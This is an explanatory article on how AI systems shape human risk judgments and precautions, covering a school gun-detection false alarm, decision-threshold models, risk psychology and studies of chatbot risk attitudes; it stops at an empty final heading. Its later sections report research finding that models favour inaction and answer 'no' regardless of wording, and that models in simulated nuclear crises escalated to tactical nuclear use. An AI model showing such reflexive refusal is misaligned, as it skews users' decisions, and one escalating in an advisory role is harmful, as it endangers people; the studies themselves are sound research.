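# How AI Systems Influence Human Risk Perception and Precautionary Decisions

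## How people judge risk and when they take precautions

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Psychologists began studying it closely in the 1970s, when the public and technical experts kept disagreeing about dangers such as nuclear power. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply some of the information people use to make these judgments. Courts and hospitals use software that estimates the chance of a bad outcome, cameras trigger alarms, chatbots answer questions about symptoms and savings, and ranking algorithms select which news about dangers people see on their phones. Any of these can make someone more or less cautious than the facts warrant.

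On the evening of 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as possibly holding a gun. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The software, made by Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert staff review any alert above a set likelihood and pass it to school security, who decide whether to involve the police.

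The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). By 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol car arrived at 7:23. The student and three friends later sued. According to their complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers, several with guns drawn, forced the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

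The Baltimore Banner reported that a state inspector general found the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the image of the student's hand and missed the cancellation. The inspector also found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. This alert had a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

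People don't call the police about a teenager holding a snack, so the software's output clearly changed the decision. The same kind of system can also matter when it raises no alarm. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school was running Omnilert's software, which raised no alarm because the gun never came into view of the cameras it was monitoring. The school had no metal detectors. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes critics who think metal detectors would probably have found the weapon. There is no evidence that the school lacked them because of the cameras, but a school that trusts its cameras may well do less checking of other kinds.

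To explain how an AI system's output changes what a person does about a danger, and when that change is for the worse, we need a model of what a precaution is worth and some knowledge of how people's judgments differ from that model.

### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that prevents it completely. Someone who takes the precaution pays *C* for certain. Someone who does not will lose *L* with probability *p*, which comes to *p* × *L* on average. Taking the precaution is the cheaper course, on average, when

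*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is the decision threshold: the probability of harm above which the person takes the precaution.

Suppose a shopkeeper can spend 10,000 on flood barriers to protect stock worth 200,000. The barriers are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. If she puts the chance at 3%, her expected loss is 6,000 and she does nothing. If a forecast persuades her that the chance is 6%, her expected loss is 12,000 and she buys the barriers. She also buys them at 3% if she comes to believe a flood would cost her 400,000, because the threshold then falls to 2.5%. In both cases her decision changes even though the actual risk has not. She can also be led to underestimate the risk. If the true chance is 6% but she is shown 3%, she leaves the stock unprotected.

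Precautions rarely work completely. Flood barriers that stop only half of floods save half as much on average as barriers that stop them all, so the chance of a flood must be twice as high, 10% instead of 5%, before they are worth installing. An AI system that overstates how well a precaution works can therefore lead people to take it without changing their view of the danger.

People also differ in how much they mind a possible loss. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) models a person's willingness to pay for a risky option as its expected value minus *b* times its perceived risk, where *b* is the person's attitude to risk. The threshold model can include a similar attitude as a weight *w* on the expected loss, so that the person acts when *w* × *p* × *L* exceeds *C*. A shopkeeper with a weight of 2 has a threshold of 2.5%, although she agrees with her neighbour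 about how likely the river is to flood and how much the stock is worth.

### Four routes of influence

An AI system can therefore move a precautionary decision in four ways.

| Route | What the system's output changes | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived probability | How likely the harm seems | *p* goes from 3% to 6% and passes the 5% threshold |
| Perceived severity | How bad the harm seems | *L* goes from 200,000 to 400,000 and the threshold falls to 2.5% |
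| Weight on risk | How much avoiding the harm counts against other goals | *w* goes from 1 to 2 and the threshold falls to 2.5% |
| Deference | Whether the person makes a judgment at all | She buys barriers because the system flagged her shop, with no *p* or *L* in mind |

Playing down the burden of a precaution changes the weight a person gives to risk, since it alters how the harm compares with everything else they want. Deference is different because someone who acts on a flag without weighing anything may have no belief about the danger for a researcher to measure. Correcting the probability on the screen would also not affect a person who never read it.

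A person's choice alone does not show what led to it. The shopkeeper's threshold for buying barriers falls to 2.5% whether she comes to think a flood would be twice as bad or comes to care twice as much about avoiding the same harm, and she buys them in both cases. Finding out which changed requires asking her how likely she thinks a flood is, how bad it would be and what she would give up to avoid it.

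The Kenwood record is ambiguous in the same way. The principal studied the image, which suggests the decision was not pure deference to the software. The picture may have made a gun seem likely, or the principal may have thought a gun unlikely but found even a small chance of a school shooting intolerable. The officers who drew their weapons were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which included none of the software's uncertainty.

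### Dread and the unknown

People do not judge danger by expected deaths alone, so studying how they judge it means looking beyond probability and severity. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Besides judging overall risk or benefit, the participants rated each item on nine scales, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly.

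Ratings on the nine scales were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two underlying dimensions, which Slovic later named dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risks are catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. Unknown risks are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Nuclear power scored near the extreme on both dimensions.

Much of this held up when Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans and the same 30 items. The participants' ranking of the risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Two dimensions again accounted for most of the variation in the nine ratings (84%, compared with 80% in the original), and the share accounted for by dread rose from 21% to 37%.

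Other parts did not replicate, including one that bears directly on precaution. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, 77 on a scale where the safest item gets 10, yet participants on average rated their current risk as close to acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but the participants who had rated risks wanted them almost eight times safer. An AI system that makes a danger seem larger therefore does not necessarily make people want more protection from it. The newer study also gives little support to the idea that people simply fear the unknown. When dread and being unknown were analyzed together, perceived risk was higher for more dreaded activities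 but lower for less known ones.

Both studies use averages over small groups. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), 382 people rated 24 activities, including newer worries such as global warming and fake news online. The two dimensions appeared clearly in the averages, but individual ratings supported them only modestly. Dread is a good guide to which topics will alarm a population, but a much poorer one to how a particular user will respond to a warning.

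### Feelings and examples

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had the same people rate both risks and benefits, and found a very strong inverse relationship between the two ratings. People tended to judge risky things as less useful and useful things as less risky. The two earlier studies had different people rate risks and benefits, and found no such link. The pattern seems odd, because actual risks and benefits give no reason for it. Surgery, for example, is both dangerous and very useful.

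One explanation for the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both from their general good or bad feeling about something. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In the first, participants judged hazards under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse link grew stronger. In the second, participants read short texts stating that a technology such as nuclear power had high or low risks, or high or low benefits. Texts that mentioned only risk also shifted judgments of benefit, and texts that mentioned only benefit shifted judgments of risk.

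In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues reran the second experiment in two larger studies. The original correlation was −0.74, with a margin of error from −0.92 to −0.30, and the replication again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies. However, telling people that a technology had low benefits no longer made it seem riskier. The rest of the finding is solid enough to matter for AI advice. A chatbot that speaks enthusiastically about a treatment's benefits may make the treatment seem less risky to the patient, even if it says nothing false about side effects.

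Memory also affects how people judge risk. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) read people lists of names in which one sex had slightly fewer names, but those names were more famous. Of 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), participants judged that accidents, which make the news, kill about as many people as disease. Disease actually killed roughly fifteen times as many.

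The evidence here is mixed. In the best-known demonstration from the 1973 paper, people thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of words than in third place. That result held up poorly when Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) tested more letters, but the famous-names result is more robust. Vivid examples do appear to make an event seem more likely, and part of their effect may be emotional, since recalling a disaster is also unpleasant. Software that selects stories is also selecting examples, and it is part of a wider process. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how people and media make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it.

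### The same facts in other words

Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or formats. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine an unusual Asian disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

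Two hundred saved out of 600 is 400 dead, so *p* and *L* are the same in each version. The difference was in the weight people gave to the risk. The effect is among the better replicated in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size.

Describing outcomes as losses can make people take more risk. In the disease problem, people facing certain deaths preferred to gamble. But John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker (1980) found that more people would choose a small certain loss over a gamble on a larger one when the problem called the certain loss an insurance premium. An AI system that frames everything as losses could therefore push users towards a precaution or away from it, depending on whether the wording draws attention to the harm or to what they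 must give up to avoid it.

Sometimes probability hardly affects people's decisions, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect. The usual evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, 2001), in which participants said what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. To avoid losing 20 dollars, they would pay a median of 1 dollar when the chance was 1% and 18 dollars when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the figures were 7 dollars and 10 dollars, so the price rose by less than half when the shock became 99 times as likely. In threshold terms, the decision then depends almost entirely on *L* and hardly at all on *p*. The same insensitivity can also lead people to neglect a danger, when they round a small risk down to nothing.

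This finding needs more caution than framing does. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated a companion experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star, and did not find the effect. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) suggested that the shock result arose because a shock, unlike a dollar amount, is hard to multiply by a percentage. If they are right, emotion has less to do with the result, but the practical problem remains because most of the harms people worry about aren't measured in dollars either.

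### Precaution by acting and by waiting

In a precautionary decision, someone bears a burden now to avoid a possible harm later. Often the precaution is an action, such as evacuating a town, detaining a suspect, removing a child from a home, or launching a strike before an enemy can. The United States government defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by arguing that waiting until the threat was certain would be waiting too long. In other cases the precaution is to hold back, which is what people usually associate with caution, as when a regulator withholds approval from a drug.

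Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) described a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Counting deaths alone, a parent should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. On average, people would tolerate only about half that many deaths, so they would refuse some vaccines that were less deadly than the flu.

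Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reproduced the finding that people judge a harmful act to be worse than an equally harmful omission, but the role of this bias in vaccination decisions is disputed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) argued that flaws in the questions used in earlier vaccine studies had made the bias look larger than it was, and they found little of it when they changed the questions.

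Omission bias can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether the precaution is to act or to wait. It discourages people from vaccinating but encourages them to withhold a new drug. Whether an AI system makes people "more cautious" therefore depends on which option counts as the precaution, and for whom. For example, a chatbot's advice to hold off on a treatment is cautious about side effects but not about the illness.

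### The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments have tried to turn caution into a rule. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a modest form of the precautionary principle because the measures must still be cost-effective. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, went further. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

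In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued against the stronger form of the precautionary principle on the grounds that precautions carry their own risks. A regulator who delays a medicine for fear of side effects leaves patients untreated, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Since regulating and not regulating both threaten someone, a rule against creating threats forbids both and gives no guidance.

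The threshold model can also account for harm caused by the precaution itself. If the precaution may cause a loss *M* with probability *q*, it is worth taking only when *p* × *L* exceeds *C* + *q* × *M*. Suppose the shopkeeper's barriers have a 1% chance of diverting water into a neighbour's house and causing a loss of 500,000. If she counts the neighbour's loss, her expected cost of acting rises from 10,000 to 15,000, and her threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%. At Kenwood, the possible harm from the precaution included an officer shooting a boy who moved the wrong way.

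Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle seems to give clear advice because people using it look at some risks and ignore others. In his account, the habits described above lead them to focus on examples that come easily to mind, outcomes they dread, and worst cases whose probability they ignore. An alert that shows the chance that a gun is present, but not the risks of an armed response, encourages the same one-sided view.

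Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that he has refuted a version few of them hold. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, confines the principle to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, where the possible outcomes are realistic and some are intolerable, and where decision-makers care little about what they would gain by taking the chance. In those cases, he thinks it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds a consistency requirement that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid that precaution.

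The reply works, but it keeps the principle from causing paralysis only by applying it to fewer decisions. Sunstein accepts something similar for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Many decisions that involve AI fall outside this narrower scope. A district with thousands of past alerts, for example, has a fair idea of how often one turns out to be a gun, and it can weigh the drawbacks of a police response against that figure.

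### What "too cautious" could mean

One standard is accuracy. A person is too cautious if she perceives more risk than the facts support, and not cautious enough if she perceives less. This is easy to check when there is a record of outcomes. For example, if less than 1% of gun alerts lead to police action, someone who reads a 90% rating as the chance of a real gun greatly overestimates the risk. How much harm such a mistake does depends on how far the true chance is from the threshold at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. If the true chance of a flood is 3%, buying the barriers wastes 4,000 on average, because they cost 10,000 and prevent an expected loss of only 6,000. If it is 20%, failing to buy them loses 30,000 on average.

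People with the same correct beliefs may reasonably act differently, so accuracy alone cannot determine whether a decision is too cautious. A shopkeeper with no savings might buy barriers when the risk is 3%, while her wealthy neighbour might not. By the standard of a person's own values, a decision is too cautious if it is more cautious than the one they would make with accurate information and time to think. This standard covers cases where a chatbot doubles the weight a user gives to a remote danger, which can lead to a decision the user would not endorse even if all their estimates are correct. But it is much harder to apply than a test of accuracy, because preferences shift with wording, as the disease problem showed, and there is no simple way to tell which preference is the real one.

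The third standard is agreed policy. Other people bear the burden when judges, caseworkers and school principals are cautious, so these officials' private tolerance for risk is a poor guide. An institution can set the threshold instead. At Kenwood, the policy was that central safety staff would validate or cancel each alert, and police would be called only for validated alerts. The call at 7:17 was too cautious under that rule, whatever the principal believed about the image.

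The superintendent's defence also rested on policy. She said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program did what it should by signalling an alert for people to check. That reasonably defends the alert but not the armed response, because the two steps have different thresholds. Checking a picture takes staff a minute, so an alert may be worth having even if only one in several hundred is real. Sending officers with drawn guns does far more harm, much of it to the teenagers they surround, so it calls for a much higher probability that there is a gun.

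## Whether AI models overstate risk and favour caution

When a chatbot tells someone with a headache to go to hospital, it may be overstating the chance that something is seriously wrong, or it may have the chance about right but give heavy weight to avoiding a small danger. The user gets the same advice either way, but better medical information would correct only the overstated probability. It would not change a model that gives too much weight to risk.

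A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, bears no financial or physical risk itself, so its "risk attitude" is only a pattern in which options it picks over many trials when the options differ in risk. Because so many people take advice from the same few models, a tendency too slight to notice in one conversation can still shift a large number of decisions.

### Lotteries and endowments

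Researchers have borrowed their tests from economics, and the simplest is a choice between lotteries. One question from a survey used in financial planning offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The cash has the lowest average payout, so anyone who takes it gives up expected money for certainty, which economists call risk aversion.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) put the survey's 13 questions to six small open models. With neutral instructions, all six scored in the survey's average band for risk tolerance. Scores changed greatly with the instructions, however. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 (average) by default, 15.9 (low) when the prompt called for caution and 44.6 (high) when it called for boldness.

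Another common test asks the model to divide money between a safe option and a risky one. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the model has 10 dollars and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average (0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars). A model that maximised its average winnings would bet all 10 dollars, so the amount it holds back measures its risk aversion.

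That only works if the model understands the bet as the researchers do. "Win two and a half times the amount you bet" could also mean that a winner gets back $2.50 for each dollar bet, including the stake. The profit on a win is then $1.50, and each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average. A model that reads the sentence this way and bets nothing has done the arithmetic correctly and may not be averse to risk.

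A model may also have no consistent attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues fitted several standard economic theories of choice to each model's answers on randomly generated lotteries. The best theory predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those made by a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, where random guessing would get about half right. A risk-aversion score for the second model would therefore describe very little of its behaviour.

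### Misreading a risk and disliking it

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of misreading by asking models to judge the danger and make the decision separately. In the investment task, a model receives noisy signals about a market, rates its danger from 0 to 100, and divides a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility. The other two tasks are steering a drone through wind the model cannot observe directly and assigning an urgency level to a patient.

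If one model rates the market's danger at 70, another rates it at 40, and the first invests less, the difference may be due only to how they interpreted the signals. If both rate the danger at 70 and one still invests less, that model gives more weight to risk.

To compare models over the whole range of danger, the researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive. They then fitted a curve *E*(*x*), which gives the expected category when the rated danger, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is *x*. The index of risk attitude is the area under that curve:

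attitude = ∫₀¹ *E*(*x*) d*x*

The index runs from 1 to 5, and a lower value means more caution. It averages over every level of rated danger, so a model does not count as cautious just because it rates everything as dangerous. The steepness of the curve separately measures how strongly the model's decisions respond when its danger rating rises.

The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, with 100 trials of each task. Five of the six kept the same order of caution in all three tasks, so a model that was more cautious than another with drones was also more cautious with patients and with money. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive of the six with drones and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Steepness varied from task to task, and the models had no stable order on it.

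The models were also not unusually cautious. One hundred people completed the same tasks, and their attitudes ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models' attitudes fell in a narrow range near the human average. Sun and colleagues suggest that the narrow range comes from alignment, the further training that developers use to make a model behave as they intend, but they concede that behaviour alone cannot establish this. Six models would also tend to span a narrower range than 100 people even if alignment had no effect.

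Two details of the tasks make it harder to separate judgments of risk from decisions. In the drone task, the model rated the danger after the flight, when it had a record of its own steering. The triage task penalised underrating a patient's urgency more heavily than overrating it, so some of the caution there was compliance with the rules.

### Fine-tuning and risk aversion

Ouyang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that alignment makes models cautious. They gave five tests to 50 models, repeating each question 100 times, and found large differences between models. In a 10-dollar bet, two of Google's small Gemma models staked nothing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked 9.56 dollars on average.

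The paper describes these differences as stable risk personas. The models' ranking stayed fairly consistent when the stakes were 10 or 100 times larger, but was less consistent across different kinds of test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had bet nearly everything, tended to pick safer options when choosing among six gambles. Gemma-2-9B, which had bet nothing, put about 70% of its money into a stock fund when the alternative was Treasury bonds.

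Models with better scores on a public safety ranking tended to be more risk-averse, but the link was weak. Safety rank accounted for about 9% of the variation in how willing the models said they were to take risks, and about 8% of the variation in how much they put into stocks. To test whether one causes the other, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model with few safeguards, on a standard set of 178 questions with good and bad answers. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer declines to help. The researchers trained one version on the harmlessness examples, one on helpfulness, one on honesty and one on all three.

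| Test | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of 10 dollars | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Money put into stocks (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three traits was more cautious than the original on every test. Results for the single-trait versions were mixed, and those trained only on helpfulness or only on honesty put more money into stocks than the original. When asked directly, all four fine-tuned versions described themselves as risk-averse every time. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how the original described itself, with mostly neutral answers in one and mostly risk-loving answers in another, so the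 betting and investment tests are better evidence of a change.

The caution was also hard to undo. When the prompt told the models to act as risk-loving agents, the original model bet 8.76 dollars and the version trained on all three traits bet nothing. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a lasting aversion to risk, but it could partly be a loss of responsiveness to instructions. Among the six gambles, the trained version picked the second-safest in every trial, whether the prompt told it to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. A risk-averse model should choose the safest gamble when told to avoid risk. The trained version's accuracy on a sentiment-recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%, although most of its other abilities changed little. However, its stated willingness to take risks still rose and fell with the instructions, so it had not stopped responding altogether.

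The researchers repeated the full fine-tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and small Llama and Qwen models. Across the five models, including Mistral, a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the test. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five models, and Mistral changed the most. GPT-4o already answered 98% of the harmlessness questions correctly, and neither its ethics score nor its risk-taking changed much. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can make a weakly aligned model much more cautious, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's caution comes from such training.

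Wang and colleagues' scores are weak evidence in the same direction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8 for risk tolerance without instruction training and 25.6 with it, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.9 without it and 22.7 with it. All four scores are still average by the survey's standard.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the change would carry over to a realistic task. They gave the Mistral versions transcripts of calls between S&P 500 companies and investors from 2015 to 2019, and had them score each company's plans for capital spending over the next year, from −1 for a substantial cut to 1 for a substantial increase. The scores averaged 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version trained on all three traits. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 30 models, reported the same averages.

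The 2025 paper warns that heavily aligned models could lead firms to invest far too little. This is hard to judge from its scores, because "no change" and "the transcript gave no information" both counted as zero. An average of 0.001 could come from a model that predicts flat spending or from one that mostly makes no prediction. A manager might reasonably ignore a response with no prediction, but a forecast of flat spending could lead to a smaller budget.

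The study also compared the scores with the companies' later investment. Scores from the honest version had a strong statistical link to it, while scores from the version trained on all three traits had no significant link. The paper concludes that a little alignment improves forecasts and too much ruins them. But the choice of model made almost no difference to how well the whole analysis predicted investment. Every analysis also included facts such as the company's cash flow and debt, and every one explained 87.3% of the variation in investment.

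### Inaction and the word "no"

In all these bets, the cautious choice is to hold back. In other cases, such as vaccination, the precaution may be to act, and a model that favours doing nothing will then make people less careful. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models strongly favour doing nothing.

Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and that 13 of the dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, which is a stronger form of the omission bias that people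 also have.

The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic than people. The models' choices again depended on whether an option required action. One question concerned a job that the holder hates but that helps many people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

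A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". For example, if someone is in an important meeting while a roommate has a serious problem, a person who favours staying will answer "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so their advice could reverse with the wording. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. In that study, the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, according to 404 Media.

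Omission bias always favours waiting, but a bias towards "no" works against whichever option the user mentions. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I go to hospital tonight?" and "Is it all right to wait until morning?", making the user less cautious in the first case and more cautious in the second.

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. As Dolan describes it, the version fine-tuned for chat showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases may therefore come from fine-tuning a model to be a chatbot, rather than from fine-tuning in general. This agrees with Ouyang and colleagues' result, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

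Models' tendency to answer "no" may partly reflect the format of the question rather than a judgment. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question, in English, raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. If a model's preference depends on how the options are labelled, it is a poor guide to what the model will advise in conversation.

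*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough test of recent models, with 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In a yes-or-no question, the verdict, the word ("yes" or "no") and the position of the answer on the page all change together. Huang varied them separately across 20 dilemmas. The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models instead favoured one verdict, which the usual test would miss because their answers hardly changed when the question was flipped.

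Huang also let models state their decisions in free text and had another model record the verdicts. These agreed closely with a separate graded measure of each model's position (median correlation 0.87). People mostly talk to chatbots in free text, so the yes-no figures from forced-choice studies probably overstate how often a user's wording reverses the advice. Huang's results provide less evidence about omission bias, which Cheung and colleagues found as a separate effect.

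### Models that take risks

Some models readily endorse drastic action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* posed the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling the lever in 99.2% of 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o did so in 41.5%. When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The questions came in only one form, which Huang's results show can greatly distort the totals. Even so, these answers suggest that not every chatbot favours inaction.

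Context can also change how much risk the same model takes. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether five models take more risk to avoid losses than to secure gains, as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory predicts people do. Each scenario offered a choice between a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. All three options are worth 0.5 points on average, so a model's choice reflects its attitude to risk. In the loss version, the points were losses prevented.

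The models' willingness to take risks varied widely between scenarios. As coach of a team in a championship game, they chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when losing and 0.8% of the time when the score was tied. In a scenario about changing careers, the loss framing instead made them more cautious, and they played safe in 87.2% of decisions framed as losses and 41.6% of those framed as gains. In a business merger scenario, they were cautious in both versions, and no model ever chose the riskiest option.

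The models' choices make sense in both versions of the championship scenario, because the versions differ in their facts as well as their wording. Holding the opponent to half a point less was enough to win the tied game, but it would not save a team that was 15 points behind with two minutes left. The career scenario is better evidence that the models learn different habits from different kinds of text.

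When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent between the options every time. He concludes that the biases come from the language of the scenarios. This may be right, but the sample of o3's reasoning that he prints relies on the assumption that an outcome's value is strictly proportional to its size, which by itself implies indifference between options with the same average.

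Payne's military scenarios are relevant to a long-running worry about models that advise governments. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight simulated nations that interacted over a series of turns. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and models used nuclear weapons in rare cases. In Payne's 2025 tests, models chose to match the other side's force 74.8% of the time when a border dispute was framed as a loss, and 32.5% when it was framed as a gain. But across three English-language crises, they chose outright escalation only once in more than 700 decisions. In a French translation of the border dispute, they chose it 6.4% of the time in the loss version and 3.3% in the gain version.

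Models showed less restraint in longer games. In simulated nuclear crises that Payne published in 2026, newer models played against one another over many turns and used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. When a model makes one choice from a list that gives the aggressive option a 75% chance of failure, it has an obvious reason to avoid that option. In a long game, it has to estimate the odds itself while an opponent puts pressure on it. Results from single questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will be cautious in a crisis.

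Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased Echoes*, found that investment portfolios suggested by language models were riskier than a benchmark index fund. The portfolios were more concentrated in particular countries and industries and followed recent trends more closely. A model that refuses a small gamble in a test can still recommend such a portfolio, because the recommendation isn't labelled as a gamble. The right amount of risk also depends on the client. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models matched their choices to a described person reasonably well in simple cases and less well in complex ones.

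### Errors in both directions

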